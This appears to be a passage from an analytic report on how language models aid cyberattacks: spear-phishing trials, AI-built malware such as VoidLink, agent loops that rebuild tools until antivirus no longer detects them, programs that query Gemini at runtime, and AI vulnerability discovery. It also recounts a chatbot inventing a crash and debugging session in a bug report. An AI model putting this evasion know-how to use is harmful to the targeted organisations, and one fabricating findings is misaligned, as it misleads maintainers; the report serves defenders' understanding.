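In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails written by GPT-4 did better than ordinary phishing emails but clearly worse than those written by people who followed a set of rules for making an email credible and relevant. A year later the gap seemed to have closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool for spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person. The tool searched the web for each participant, wrote a profile and composed an email to match. It found accurate and useful information for 88% of participants and profiled the wrong person for 4%. Participants clicked on 54% of its emails, and on 56% when a researcher could correct the emails first.

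The participants were mostly students and others around universities, who had signed up for a $5 gift card and expected "targeted marketing emails". Each of the four groups had about 25 people, so the true rate behind a result of 54% could be between roughly 35% and 72%. The groups were large enough to show that the AI emails beat the generic one, but far too small to show that they equalled the expert's. The expert also wrote a single invitation to join a research project, sent to everyone in that group, so the study did not compare the AI emails with ones that a person had tailored to each reader.

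The labour savings are more certain. When the researchers did the tool's work by hand for four targets, it took them about 34 minutes per target. The tool did it for about four cents.

The same figures appear in later publications. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) is the journal version and reports the same click rates from the same 101 people, so it is not new evidence. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) states that phishing operations with AI reach click rates of 54%, against roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Microsoft presents these rates as observations from real attacks but gives no sample or method, and both numbers match those from the 2024 trial. Without a source, they should not count as field data. Microsoft also calls the difference a 450% increase,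 but 54 is 4.5 times 12, a 350% increase.

The best evidence so far comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 7,741 employees during a German university's phishing training. The researchers started with only email addresses and found public information about 4,010 of the employees. Models small enough to run on the researchers' own machines read up to five web pages per person and wrote personalised emails to 3,310 people. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 using the same information, with five minutes to read it and two minutes to write. Everyone else received a generic email, either a human-written password-reset scam or an AI-written survey invitation.

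Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, from 3.9% for generic emails to 10.0%. The effect of personalisation itself is probably smaller. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, while most recipients of the generic emails had none and may click less for other reasons, such as hardly using their accounts. The researchers anticipated this and sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. Between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the group and the email, for an average of just under 6%. The click rate for personalised emails was about 1.7 times that average. Some of the remaining difference may come from the subject matter, as the personalised emails tended to be about things like conferences and collaborations rather than passwords.

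The models' personalised emails worked least well on the employees with the most public information. In that third of employees, 6.3% clicked, about half the rate of the other two groups. The models reused less of their source material when they had more of it, which may have made the emails vaguer. People with large public profiles may also be used to unsolicited invitations.

The human researcher's 24.2% came from only 24 clicks, but the gap is too large to be chance. In the 2024 trial, AI and expert tied. One likely reason the results differ is that the expert in 2026 wrote to each person individually. Another is that Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model at the time, while Czybik and colleagues used only models an attacker could run privately. None of the three trials compared a leading 2026 model with an expert who tailored every email.

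For most criminals, cost matters more than whether a person or an AI writes the better email. The AI emails cost about $0.03 each, so an attacker would pay around $0.30 per click at a 10% click rate. The human researcher spent about 29 minutes per click. Writing by hand still makes sense for a few valuable targets, but not for 3,000 university employees.

BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, argues that click rates in real attacks are probably higher. The models were simple, and the staff had received training and knew that a phishing exercise was coming. But the university had also set its spam filter to let every email through, whereas real phishing emails would have to get past it. Click rates also vary so much between workplaces that they mean little on their own. Czybik and colleagues cite a trial by Weinz and colleagues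 with 36,699 recipients, in which click rates for unpersonalised AI-written emails exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies.

Other researchers avoid sending such emails to their targets for ethical reasons. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), volunteers instead rate how suspicious AI-written emails and real phishing emails look. This tests how genuine an email looks, but people rating emails for a study probably read them more carefully than a busy office worker would.

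### Have better messages led to more break-ins?

All three trials counted clicks rather than successful intrusions. After clicking, the glassware clerk still had to type in her password. If the firm had also required a code from her phone, the attackers would have needed a way around that too.

Criminals can rent the technical part of a phishing attack. Tycoon2FA, a subscription service, intercepted victims' logins as they happened, including the second authentication step. Microsoft links it to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations since 2023, and at its peak it accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts the company blocked. In March 2026, Microsoft, Europol and others seized 330 of its web addresses. Microsoft says the disruption contributed to sustained declines in several major phishing techniques in the following quarter. The seizure did not make fluent emails harder to write,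 so the supply of emails was probably not what limited these campaigns.

Breach records support the same conclusion. Phishing's share of the breaches in Verizon's data stayed at 16%, as described earlier. *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the company's findings from June 2026. ReliaQuest thinks AI makes social engineering more polished and phishing easier to run at scale without fundamentally changing how intrusions work. A constant share doesn't rule out an effect, because the total number of breaches may have risen, or better defences may have offset better emails. There is good evidence that models make phishing cheaper and fairly good evidence that they make each email more tempting, but nobody has shown that this has led to more successful intrusions.

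Phishing fell by 8.6% among the accounts Anthropic banned. Anthropic interprets this as part of a shift from getting into networks towards working inside them, which would make sense if email was no longer attackers' main difficulty.

Attackers may also have switched from Claude to other AI tools for phishing. The small models in the German trial wrote emails that worked, and almost every notable AI tool that Google found for sale on underground forums in 2025 was advertised as helping with phishing. Attackers who still use Claude this way may be hard to catch, because a good phishing email can have exactly the same wording as an honest one. They can also send one good template to thousands of people, so they could make fewer requests without sending fewer emails.

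The fall is weak evidence of how dangerous the remaining users are, since Guru and colleagues found spear phishing about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts. AI-written phishing may have declined, or it may have increased where Anthropic can't see it.

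## Writing malware and keeping it working

Once the attackers had logged in as the glassware firm's clerk, they installed a remote-control program on her computer. Models can help attackers write such programs and change them whenever antivirus software starts to detect them. In Anthropic's study of banned users, the holders of about two-thirds of the accounts had asked Claude to write malware.

People use the phrase "AI malware" for two different things. Most of it is ordinary malware that a person wrote with a model's help and that runs without contacting a model. A few programs, such as PromptSteal, contact a model while they are running and act on the reply. Defenders can sometimes spot those requests, and the model's provider can block them, but the first kind of malware makes no such requests.

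### Recognising code that a model wrote

The easiest clues that a model wrote malware are comments, the notes in source code that the computer ignores. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described CANFAIL, malware that Russia-linked attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Comments in its code mark the blocks that do nothing. A programmer who adds useless code to confuse analysts would be unlikely to label it, so Google thinks the developer asked a model for filler and left the model's explanations in.

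LONGSTREAM, which the same report links to Russian activity in Ukraine, downloads other malware and has similar padding. It checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. Such checks make the program look like routine administrative software. The evidence that a model wrote the padding is weaker here, because malware writers had tools for adding junk code long before language models.

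For *AI malware*, Scholes (2026) interviewed two analysts at the security company Expel who look for similar traces. Aaron Walton finds scripts full of Russian comments or emojis. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry outbreak in 2017 (and is not the Hutchins of the kill chain paper), says he worked out from code alone which model a state hacking group had used. Scholes gives no independent confirmation of his claim.

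Compiling source code into a program that the computer runs directly removes the comments, even if the attacker does not. An analyst who finds a model's comments can be fairly confident that a model was involved, but can conclude almost nothing from finding none.

Some analysts also treat fast development as a clue that a model helped write malware. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes seven versions of the FunkSec ransomware built within six days. Unit 42 thinks this pace suggests AI help. Other researchers had already judged that a model wrote part of FunkSec, but the pace alone is poor evidence because programmers often rebuild a program several times a day after small changes.

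Providers have better evidence that an attacker used a model when the model is their own. Google could see that APT27, a group linked to China, was using Gemini to develop software for managing many devices. The software passed traffic through three relays, where a commercial privacy service usually has one, and it supported routers and mobile Wi-Fi units. Google infers that APT27 was probably building a relay network, which makes an intrusion seem to come from an ordinary home or mobile connection.

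Attackers who ask a commercial model for help also risk exposing themselves. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Temp.Zagros, an Iranian state group that had begun to write its own malware, gave Gemini a script to fix. The script contained an encryption key and the address of the group's command-and-control server, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

### VoidLink

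In December 2025 Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, found VoidLink, Linux malware it had not seen before. VoidLink is a framework for controlling many compromised machines, particularly in cloud services, with plug-ins for different tasks. In its first report, Check Point said VoidLink's developers had strong skills in several programming languages and a deep knowledge of operating systems.

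However, the developer had left a server open. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), the files on it included detailed plans in Chinese for three development teams and more than 30 weeks of work. The earliest plan was dated 27 November 2025. A test record from 4 December, a week later, described a working program with more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point concluded that a single person had probably directed the whole project and that an AI agent had written nearly all of it. The three teams seem to have existed only in plans that the model wrote.

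VoidLink's developer used TRAE, a programming environment with a built-in agent, and gave the model a rough design and a small existing codebase. The model expanded these into specifications, coding rules and a schedule, and the agent then built the framework from those documents in stages. The finished code follows the rules so closely that Check Point has little doubt it came from those documents. Its researchers also gave the documents to a model in TRAE and got code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. People still had to test the result, fit the parts together and refine the specifications.

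The developer may have spent the week that produced 88,000 lines rebuilding something that already worked. Talos, Cisco's research arm, found victims of VoidLink going back to September 2025, two months before the plans. Talos thinks those attacks used version 1.0 and that Check Point's documents describe version 2.0. Check Point does think the agent rewrote the original code from end to end. Lines of code are also a poor measure of a model's work, because a model can easily write more than the task needs. The total works out to roughly 12,500 lines a day, so the developer can't have read most of them carefully.

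Talos mentions a development time of around two months and thinks a small team would have struggled to match even that without AI. One week and two months are far apart, but either would be fast for a framework of this quality.

A language model helped build the VoidLink malware, which people then used by hand. Talos found no sign that the group deploying it, UAT-9921, used AI tools during its intrusions. The group got in with passwords it already had or through software flaws, and its victims were mostly technology companies. Talos can't rule out that some of these intrusions were authorised tests. VoidLink records everything its operators do and has a separate role for people who may only watch, both useful to a company that has to answer to clients or lawyers.

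Without the open server, Check Point would probably still believe that a team of experts built VoidLink. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), AI involvement is "often invisible in the finished artifact". Other frameworks may also have been built with AI, but their number is unknown.

### GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a group it calls GTG-20006, which used Claude to build and run its tools. Anthropic says that at least one operator speaks Russian and that its findings fit public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group.

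Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations. They included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group was particularly interested in drones. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days taking that system apart and learned who supplied the components and what the company planned to release next.

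The group reached some people indirectly, by compromising at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, where it had prepared fake prompts to install malware. It also took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. The targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Another campaign stole access to Microsoft 365 accounts and took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. In one of the largest thefts, a government technology authority in North Africa lost more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies.

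AI workflows did much of the routine work. They searched public sources, identified the targets' email and remote-access systems, and compiled lists of people to phish. They registered web addresses, set up servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Inside some networks, Claude ran commands, collected passwords and moved between machines under the operators' direction. It also extracted and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and registered the group's devices in victims' systems to keep the group's access.

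The operators directed the intrusions. In the phishing work, they stepped in mainly to improve workflows by editing "skills", the reusable instructions Claude Code follows for recurring jobs. As in Anthropic's other cases, people also chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic does not say how many people worked for GTG-20006 or for how many hours, so it's hard to tell how much labour the workflows saved.

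The group's toolkit included two families of Windows malware, a kit for attacking phones, a program that stole passwords saved in browsers, and a phishing platform. Agents monitored whether security products detected any of these tools. When a product did, other agents changed the tool, rebuilt it and checked again until it was no longer detected and was ready for the next operation.

### What a detection costs the attacker

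This feedback loop undermines the kill chain paper's argument that attackers expose themselves by reusing tools. Once a security company can recognise a tool, it can block that tool for all its customers, and the attackers have to pay someone to rework it.

In a hypothetical example, a security company needs a day to add a detection, and the attackers need two weeks to rework their tool by hand. Each detection then keeps the tool out of use for two weeks. If agents can rework the tool overnight, each detection stops it for only a few hours, and the company may have to start again the next morning.

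Anthropic argues that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, but it says that attackers can "at least in theory" get past traditional detections faster than defenders can produce them. That caution is justified, because its report does not give how long a rebuild took, what share of rebuilds worked or how long a rebuilt tool stayed hidden on a victim's computer. The group designed its agents to continue until a tool was undetected, but that design is not evidence that they always succeeded.

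The loop also works best against static detection, which looks for known patterns in a file. Most security products now also use behavioural detection, which watches what a program does. GTG-20006 could change its password stealer's file as often as it liked, but the program still had to read the browser's saved passwords. Agents could try to change the behaviour too, but they have fewer ways to do that without breaking the tool.

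Some evidence suggests that defenders noticed the operation. ReversingLabs, a company that sells malware analysis, says it had identified and classified the malware weeks before Anthropic's report, and credits behavioural analysis and old records. It may still have done so after victims lost data, because Anthropic published its report after the operation. Anthropic also notes that Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026. The group can't hide this delivery method by rebuilding its tools.

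Some of the group's biggest thefts may have depended very little on the loop. The group got into mailboxes by abusing normal sign-in procedures and read WhatsApp messages by linking its own devices to the victims' accounts, so there was little or no malware for a security product to find. The loop probably does make a static detection much less of a setback than it used to be. It is still unknown whether it let GTG-20006 stay ahead of its victims' defences as a whole.

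### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced PromptLock, the first known ransomware powered by AI. The program contained written instructions for a language model, which wrote scripts while the program ran to search the victim's files, copy some of them and encrypt them. ESET found the samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload files to see which security products detect them. ESET had not seen PromptLock in any attack, and its press release of 27 August called the program a proof of concept.

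PromptLock was New York University's own research, as NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* states. The researchers uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal during testing without clearly marking it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. After the researchers contacted ESET, it added a note on 3 September saying that their prototype closely resembled the PromptLock samples.

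The prototype described in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) carries out only part of a ransomware attack. It starts on a computer that the attacker has already entered. It does not try to gain administrator rights, hide from security tools or spread to other machines, and the researchers did not model negotiation or payment. Within those limits, it works without a person. The model identifies sensitive files, writes code to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and composes a ransom note that refers to the victim's own files. The code differs from one run to the next.

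Raz and colleagues used only models that anyone can download, partly because commercial providers block requests for ransomware and suspend the accounts that make them. Even the downloadable models refused a few of the tasks. Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers' estimate that a complete attack would cost about $0.70 in fees for a leading commercial model. This assumes the provider doesn't block the requests, so an attacker would struggle to get that price. The low figure reflects how little text a model has to process to carry out the whole attack.

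### Four programs that call a model

Security companies have also found programs of this kind that did not come from a university. Only one of the four below has known victims.

| Program | What it asks the model for | Found | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFlux | A new version of its own code | June 2025 | Experimental |
| PromptSteal | Commands to collect system details and documents | June 2025 | Used by APT28 against Ukraine |
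| HONESTCUE | Code that downloads and runs another program | September 2025 | Probably a proof of concept |
| PromptSpy | Where to tap on a phone's screen | February 2026 | No confirmed victims |

PromptFlux was an attempt at malware that uses Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software will not recognise it. One version sent Gemini a prompt for a complete rewrite every hour. In the samples Google examined, some features were incomplete and the developer had switched off its update function. Google found that PromptFlux could not yet compromise a device or network. Its file names resemble those that ordinary criminals use to trick a wide range of people.

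PromptSteal posed as an image generator. While the user typed descriptions of pictures, it ran commands from a freely available coding model without checking them. APT28's instructions to the model already specified what to collect and where to put it, so the model had little to do beyond writing the commands. A competent programmer could have written them into the program, but leaving them out gives antivirus software less to recognise. Analysts can look for the instructions to the model instead. Google says this was the first time it had seen malware query a model in live operations. It does not say what PromptSteal stole, but newer samples were better disguised, so APT28 apparently thought the program was worth developing.

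The HONESTCUE malware, which Google Threat Intelligence Group described in February 2026, prompts Gemini for the source code of its second stage. It compiles and runs the code in memory, so this stage leaves no file on disk for antivirus software to scan. Google notes that the request alone would probably not seem malicious. A single VirusTotal user had uploaded many samples with small changes between them, which suggests that one person or a small group was testing an idea.

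PromptSpy is Android malware that ESET found in samples uploaded from Argentina. Its main purpose is to give an attacker remote control of the phone, and it uses Gemini to keep itself running. To do this, it has to lock itself in the phone's list of recent apps, but the steps vary between manufacturers, so a fixed script would fail on many phones. PromptSpy instead sends Gemini a description of the screen, performs the tap or swipe that Gemini returns, and sends back the new screen. It repeats this until Gemini's response indicates that the app is locked.

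ESET had not seen PromptSpy on its customers' phones and thought it might be a proof of concept. But a website that distributed it and a page imitating a bank suggest that somebody intended to use it for theft in Argentina.

ESET and Google disagree somewhat about what PromptSpy could become. ESET says the model and the instructions are fixed in the code. In a May 2026 analysis, Google found that the program adds the goal to the general instructions separately, and concluded that the developers also designed it for other tasks on the phone. Both may be right, because a program can have only one goal in the known samples and still let its developers add more easily.

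### The cost of relying on an outside service

In an interview for *AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025), David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro called malware that relies on a model "distinctly more prone to failure". Google had already disabled the access keys in the samples it found, so new infections could no longer reach Gemini. Ordinary malware also needs a server for its instructions, but the attackers choose that server, and its owner, unlike Google, may not care what they do with it.

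The request can also reveal the malware. If nobody at the glassware firm uses Gemini and the clerk's computer contacts it every hour, an administrator has a reason to investigate. This clue becomes less useful each year as more companies use these services for normal work.

Attackers have tried to reduce these drawbacks. PromptSteal probably used stolen access tokens, so its requests would have been traced to somebody else's account. PromptSpy's operators can send it a new Gemini key if Google cancels the old one. QuietVault, which Google has seen in real operations, steals developers' passwords and access tokens and uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. The attacker needs no key, but the method only works on people who have such tools.

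Malware could avoid the problem by carrying its own model, but even a small capable model takes up gigabytes and needs a fairly powerful computer. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* found no confirmed public case of malware that runs its own model on a victim's machine. Attackers can also put a model on a server they control. No provider can then cut them off, but they have to pay for the hardware, and defenders can still detect the connection. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* describes a laboratory prototype, built by researchers, that uses easily accessible models to attack devices and spread between them.

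### Objections from malware analysts

Many analysts thought the programs in Google's November 2025 report were crude. Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) took the same view, adding in its headline that they are easy to detect. That assessment fits PromptFlux but is too harsh for PromptSteal and QuietVault, which Google had seen in real operations. O'Flaherty reports that more than half of the leading scanners detected QuietVault, so many may have missed it.

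Marcus Hutchins objected to the premise of PromptFlux. According to a consultant quoted by O'Flaherty, his argument is that PromptFlux has no method of its own for evading antivirus software and relies on Gemini for one, but Gemini doesn't have one either. Hutchins also told Scholes that self-rewriting malware is decades old and that criminals can already buy effective tools for it. Behavioural detection became standard largely because of such malware, so changing a program's appearance every hour does little to hide it.

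Scholes also tried to write malware with a model, both as an expert and in the role of a beginner. The beginner's malware usually didn't work. Someone with moderate skills got working malware, but it used the most common methods, which antivirus software is best at detecting. As an expert, he did his usual work a little faster but found no new techniques. He does not say which models he used or how many times he tried, so this is one experienced person's impression and is hard to generalise from.

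Later cases counter some of these objections. The clearest earlier examples of AI-written malware came from beginners or copied existing tools, but VoidLink came from a capable developer and was good enough to pass for the work of an expert team. That fits Hutchins's view that models help people who know what they are doing, but building such a framework in between a week and two months is much more than "a little faster".

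The GTG-20006 case also weakens his argument against PromptFlux. PromptFlux requested new code but could not test whether it was any better at avoiding detection. GTG-20006's agents could check the result and try again, so the model's first attempt did not have to work. PromptSpy uses the same principle on a phone's screen. However, experienced spies designed the GTG-20006 workflows, and nothing in that case suggests a beginner could have done the same.

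The best figures on how much AI malware reaches victims support the sceptics, but they are old. Unit 42 collected 405 samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 on its customers' computers. Its products raised an alert for all 12. Most of the rest were researchers' demonstrations like PromptLock, samples that companies used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached. The most widespread of the 12 was a fake recipe app, which Unit 42 counts as AI-themed because of how it attracted victims.

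Unit 42 could only look for malware that somebody had already connected with AI, so it would have missed a framework like VoidLink if the developer had secured the server. Palo Alto Networks also sells the products that detected the malware. Unit 42 published the study in August 2026, but its records of customers' computers stop in June 2025, before anyone had found VoidLink, HONESTCUE or PromptSpy.

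## Finding unknown vulnerabilities in software

The glassware firm could have stopped one step of the intrusion by updating an old server, but updating doesn't help against a zero-day. Finding such a flaw has traditionally required a specialist to patiently read a lot of code. Language models can now do much of that reading, both for the software's maintainers and for anyone else who can run a good model on the same code.

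Most of the evidence comes from maintainers, security companies and AI developers. Attackers can use the same methods, but they rarely publish what they find. Little is known about how often they use models this way, apart from one zero-day that criminals seem to have developed with AI.

### How a model searches code

A large program contains far more code than a model can process at once, so the search begins with choosing which parts to examine. Code that handles data from untrusted sources is a good place to start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a harness that maps a program's code, uses several agents to scan it, sorts their findings and writes reports.

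The model then proposes a specific flaw, such as a function that copies as many bytes as the sender specifies without checking whether they fit. The proposal is often wrong, because another part of the program may already have made the check. The agent therefore writes an input that should trigger the flaw and runs the program on it in isolation. If nothing happens, it revises or drops the proposal. A second check, by another model or a person, removes more false alarms before anyone reports the flaw to the maintainers.

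In one published example, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit for it. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations. When a device connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed document showing that it belongs to the bank, and the library has to check the signature. In outline, the hypothesis is that the library will accept a certificate that no proper authority has signed, and the test is to forge one and see whether the library accepts it. An attacker could have used the exploit to run a fake banking site that looked genuine to visitors. The flaw now has a patch.

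### What fuzzing and static analysis find

Programmers already had two kinds of automatic tool for finding flaws. One kind, the fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and checks whether it crashes. Fuzzers are best at finding memory errors, where a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for its data, and they raise few false alarms because each crash they report really happened. But someone has to build the program and connect it to the fuzzer, and the inputs may never reach code that runs only under unusual settings. A fuzzer would also normally miss a flaw like the one in wolfSSL, because the library doesn't crash when it accepts a forged certificate.

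Static analysis checks code against rules without running it. It can cover every line, including those that rarely run, and it is good at catching known mistakes, such as using a function that doesn't limit how much data it copies. But it raises many false alarms, because a general rule can't account for everything else in the program. General rules also don't describe what a particular program is supposed to do.

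Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program and library that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. In his October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) listed what AI tools add to older ones. They can examine code that won't build or is meant for a different type of computer, and follow it into the other libraries it relies on. They draw on knowledge of the communication protocols that curl has to follow, and use programmers' comments as clues to what the code should do. They can also write a test that reproduces the problem.

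Language models' main weakness is judging whether a bug matters for security. A bug is a vulnerability only if somebody can use it to do harm. That depends on how people use the program, which the code may not show. The curl project still uses fuzzing and static analysis alongside its AI tools.

### From one SQLite flaw to thousands of candidates

In November 2024, Google reported that its agent Big Sleep had found a memory error in SQLite, a database engine built into phones and browsers. Google's researchers had given the agent recent changes to the code and asked it to look for related mistakes. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they learned of it, before it reached an official release. The researchers ran a fuzzer on the code for 150 CPU-hours without rediscovering the flaw. In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew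 about and were preparing to use. The company's threat analysts had picked up hints of the planned attack.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested complete systems in its AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in August 2025. The seven finalists' systems had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers had planted some of these flaws. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, roughly four-fifths, and repaired 43. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average.

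Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but they let the organisers measure what the systems missed. Nobody knows how many flaws ordinary software contains, so even a large number of finds doesn't show how thorough the search was.

OpenSSL, an encryption library used by a large share of websites, is among the most closely examined software. In January 2026, its maintainers released fixes for 12 vulnerabilities, including one of high severity. AISLE, a security start-up, had found all 12 using AI tools.

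Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, worked together using Claude Opus 4.6 and found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Fourteen were of high severity. Two versions later, Mozilla found and fixed 271 while testing Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview may not account for all of this roughly twelvefold increase, since Mozilla may also have searched more of the code, spent longer on it or used a better harness. Anthropic does not say how much work went into each search.

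In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to examine their own software. A month later, they had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants.

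Anthropic's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects is easier to assess because the company published the results of checking the model's findings. Mythos Preview produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but agreed that only 1,094 (62.4%) were of high or critical severity.

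From these shares, Anthropic estimates that the search has already uncovered nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. The estimate assumes that the 4,450 unchecked serious candidates would turn out to be serious vulnerabilities as often as those the firms checked. Anthropic does not explain how it chose which candidates were checked, and if the firms started with the most convincing ones, the true number would be lower.

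The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), rejected the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also called it "a big problem" that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but outsiders can't check most of the total without them. Anthropic cites several outside tests in which Mythos Preview came first, so Schneier's first claim is probably too strong for models in general, although the results for curl are much closer to it.

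### Why curl stopped paying for reports

The curl project used to pay a bounty to people who reported real vulnerabilities. With a chatbot, somebody could produce a convincing report in minutes and lose nothing if it was false, while the maintainers still had to read it. In his talk, Stenberg examines one such report. The supposedly faulty function did not exist, and the AI had made up both the crash and the debugging session meant to prove it.

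Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports, people stopped admitting it. Bans didn't work well either, because anyone could open a new account the next day. The curl project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes Stenberg as saying that the project had to "brake the flood in order not to drown". At the time, however, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes.

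Within months the false reports had almost disappeared. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarises an April post by Stenberg, the share of reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities had returned to about 15–16%, while the number of reports had doubled again. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the project had received hundreds of reports in the past few months, all involving AI to some extent. He described them as typically accurate, though far too long.

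Ending the bounty removed one reason to send in junk, but the models also improved around the same time. The better models probably mattered more, because maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend.

### 45 reports, five vulnerabilities

In autumn 2026, curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November, the service sent curl's maintainers 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities at once. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a suggested fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

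This 11% and the 90.6% from Anthropic's own search measure different things. The 90.6% is the share of candidates that security firms found to be real problems, and 41 of the 45 reports (91%) also identified one. The maintainers then asked whether the problem could hurt anyone, and usually decided that it could not. They have become stricter about this during 2026, which lowers their figure further. The firms also checked only candidates rated high or critical, while OSS-Scanner had rated 44 of the 45 curl reports low.

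Curl is also unusually hard to find flaws in, because so many people and tools have already looked. Mythos Preview searched its code in May, and only one low-impact issue remained after the maintainers removed false alarms (*On curl and Mythos*, anderegg.ca, 2026). On 24 August, Stenberg reported that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more. AISLE then ran its own system on the same code and sent in 29 reports, six of which became published vulnerabilities (Fort, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, 2026). Fort works for AISLE and has an interest in the comparison, but Stenberg had posted that the other two tools found nothing more before AISLE sent its reports.

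An empty result therefore shows only that one model with one harness found no more vulnerabilities. AISLE's tools have led to 35 published vulnerabilities in curl in about a year, and Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, says that no other group or person has found as many. He gives some credit to the skilled people who use the tools. AISLE's results also suggest that a good harness and careful checking can matter as much as the newest model, at least on code that has already been searched many times.

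| Search | What it reported | What held up |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final, August 2025 | 54 planted flaws, 18 others | About four-fifths of the planted flaws found |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox 148 | 22 vulnerabilities | 14 of high severity |
| Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 | 271 vulnerabilities | Mozilla fixed all 271 |
| Mythos Preview on open-source projects, May 2026 | 6,202 rated high or critical | Of 1,752 checked, 1,587 real and 1,094 high or critical |
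| AISLE on curl, August 2026 | 29 reports | 6 vulnerabilities |
| OSS-Scanner on curl, November 2026 | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 vulnerabilities, all low severity, and 36 ordinary bugs |

### What it costs to check a candidate

Checking the findings of an AI scan can cost far more than the scan itself. In his talk, Stenberg quotes an example from the security vendor Contrast Security, in which a scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them all would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

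How much of this checking goes into each real flaw depends on the share of candidates that are real:

Hours per confirmed flaw = hours per candidate ÷ share confirmed

Stenberg says that it takes hours to days to assess a report to curl. With an assumed three hours for each candidate, the formula gives these results:

| Share confirmed | Candidates per confirmed flaw | Checking time per confirmed flaw |
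|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 3.3 hours |
| 50% | 2 | 6 hours |
| 15% | 6.7 | 20 hours |
| 11% | 9 | 27 hours |
| 5% | 20 | 60 hours |

Raising the share of reports that describe real flaws from 5% to 15% saves 40 hours per flaw, while raising it from 50% to 90% saves less than three. A harness that discards most of its own false alarms is therefore very useful when the share is low, even if it occasionally discards a real flaw.

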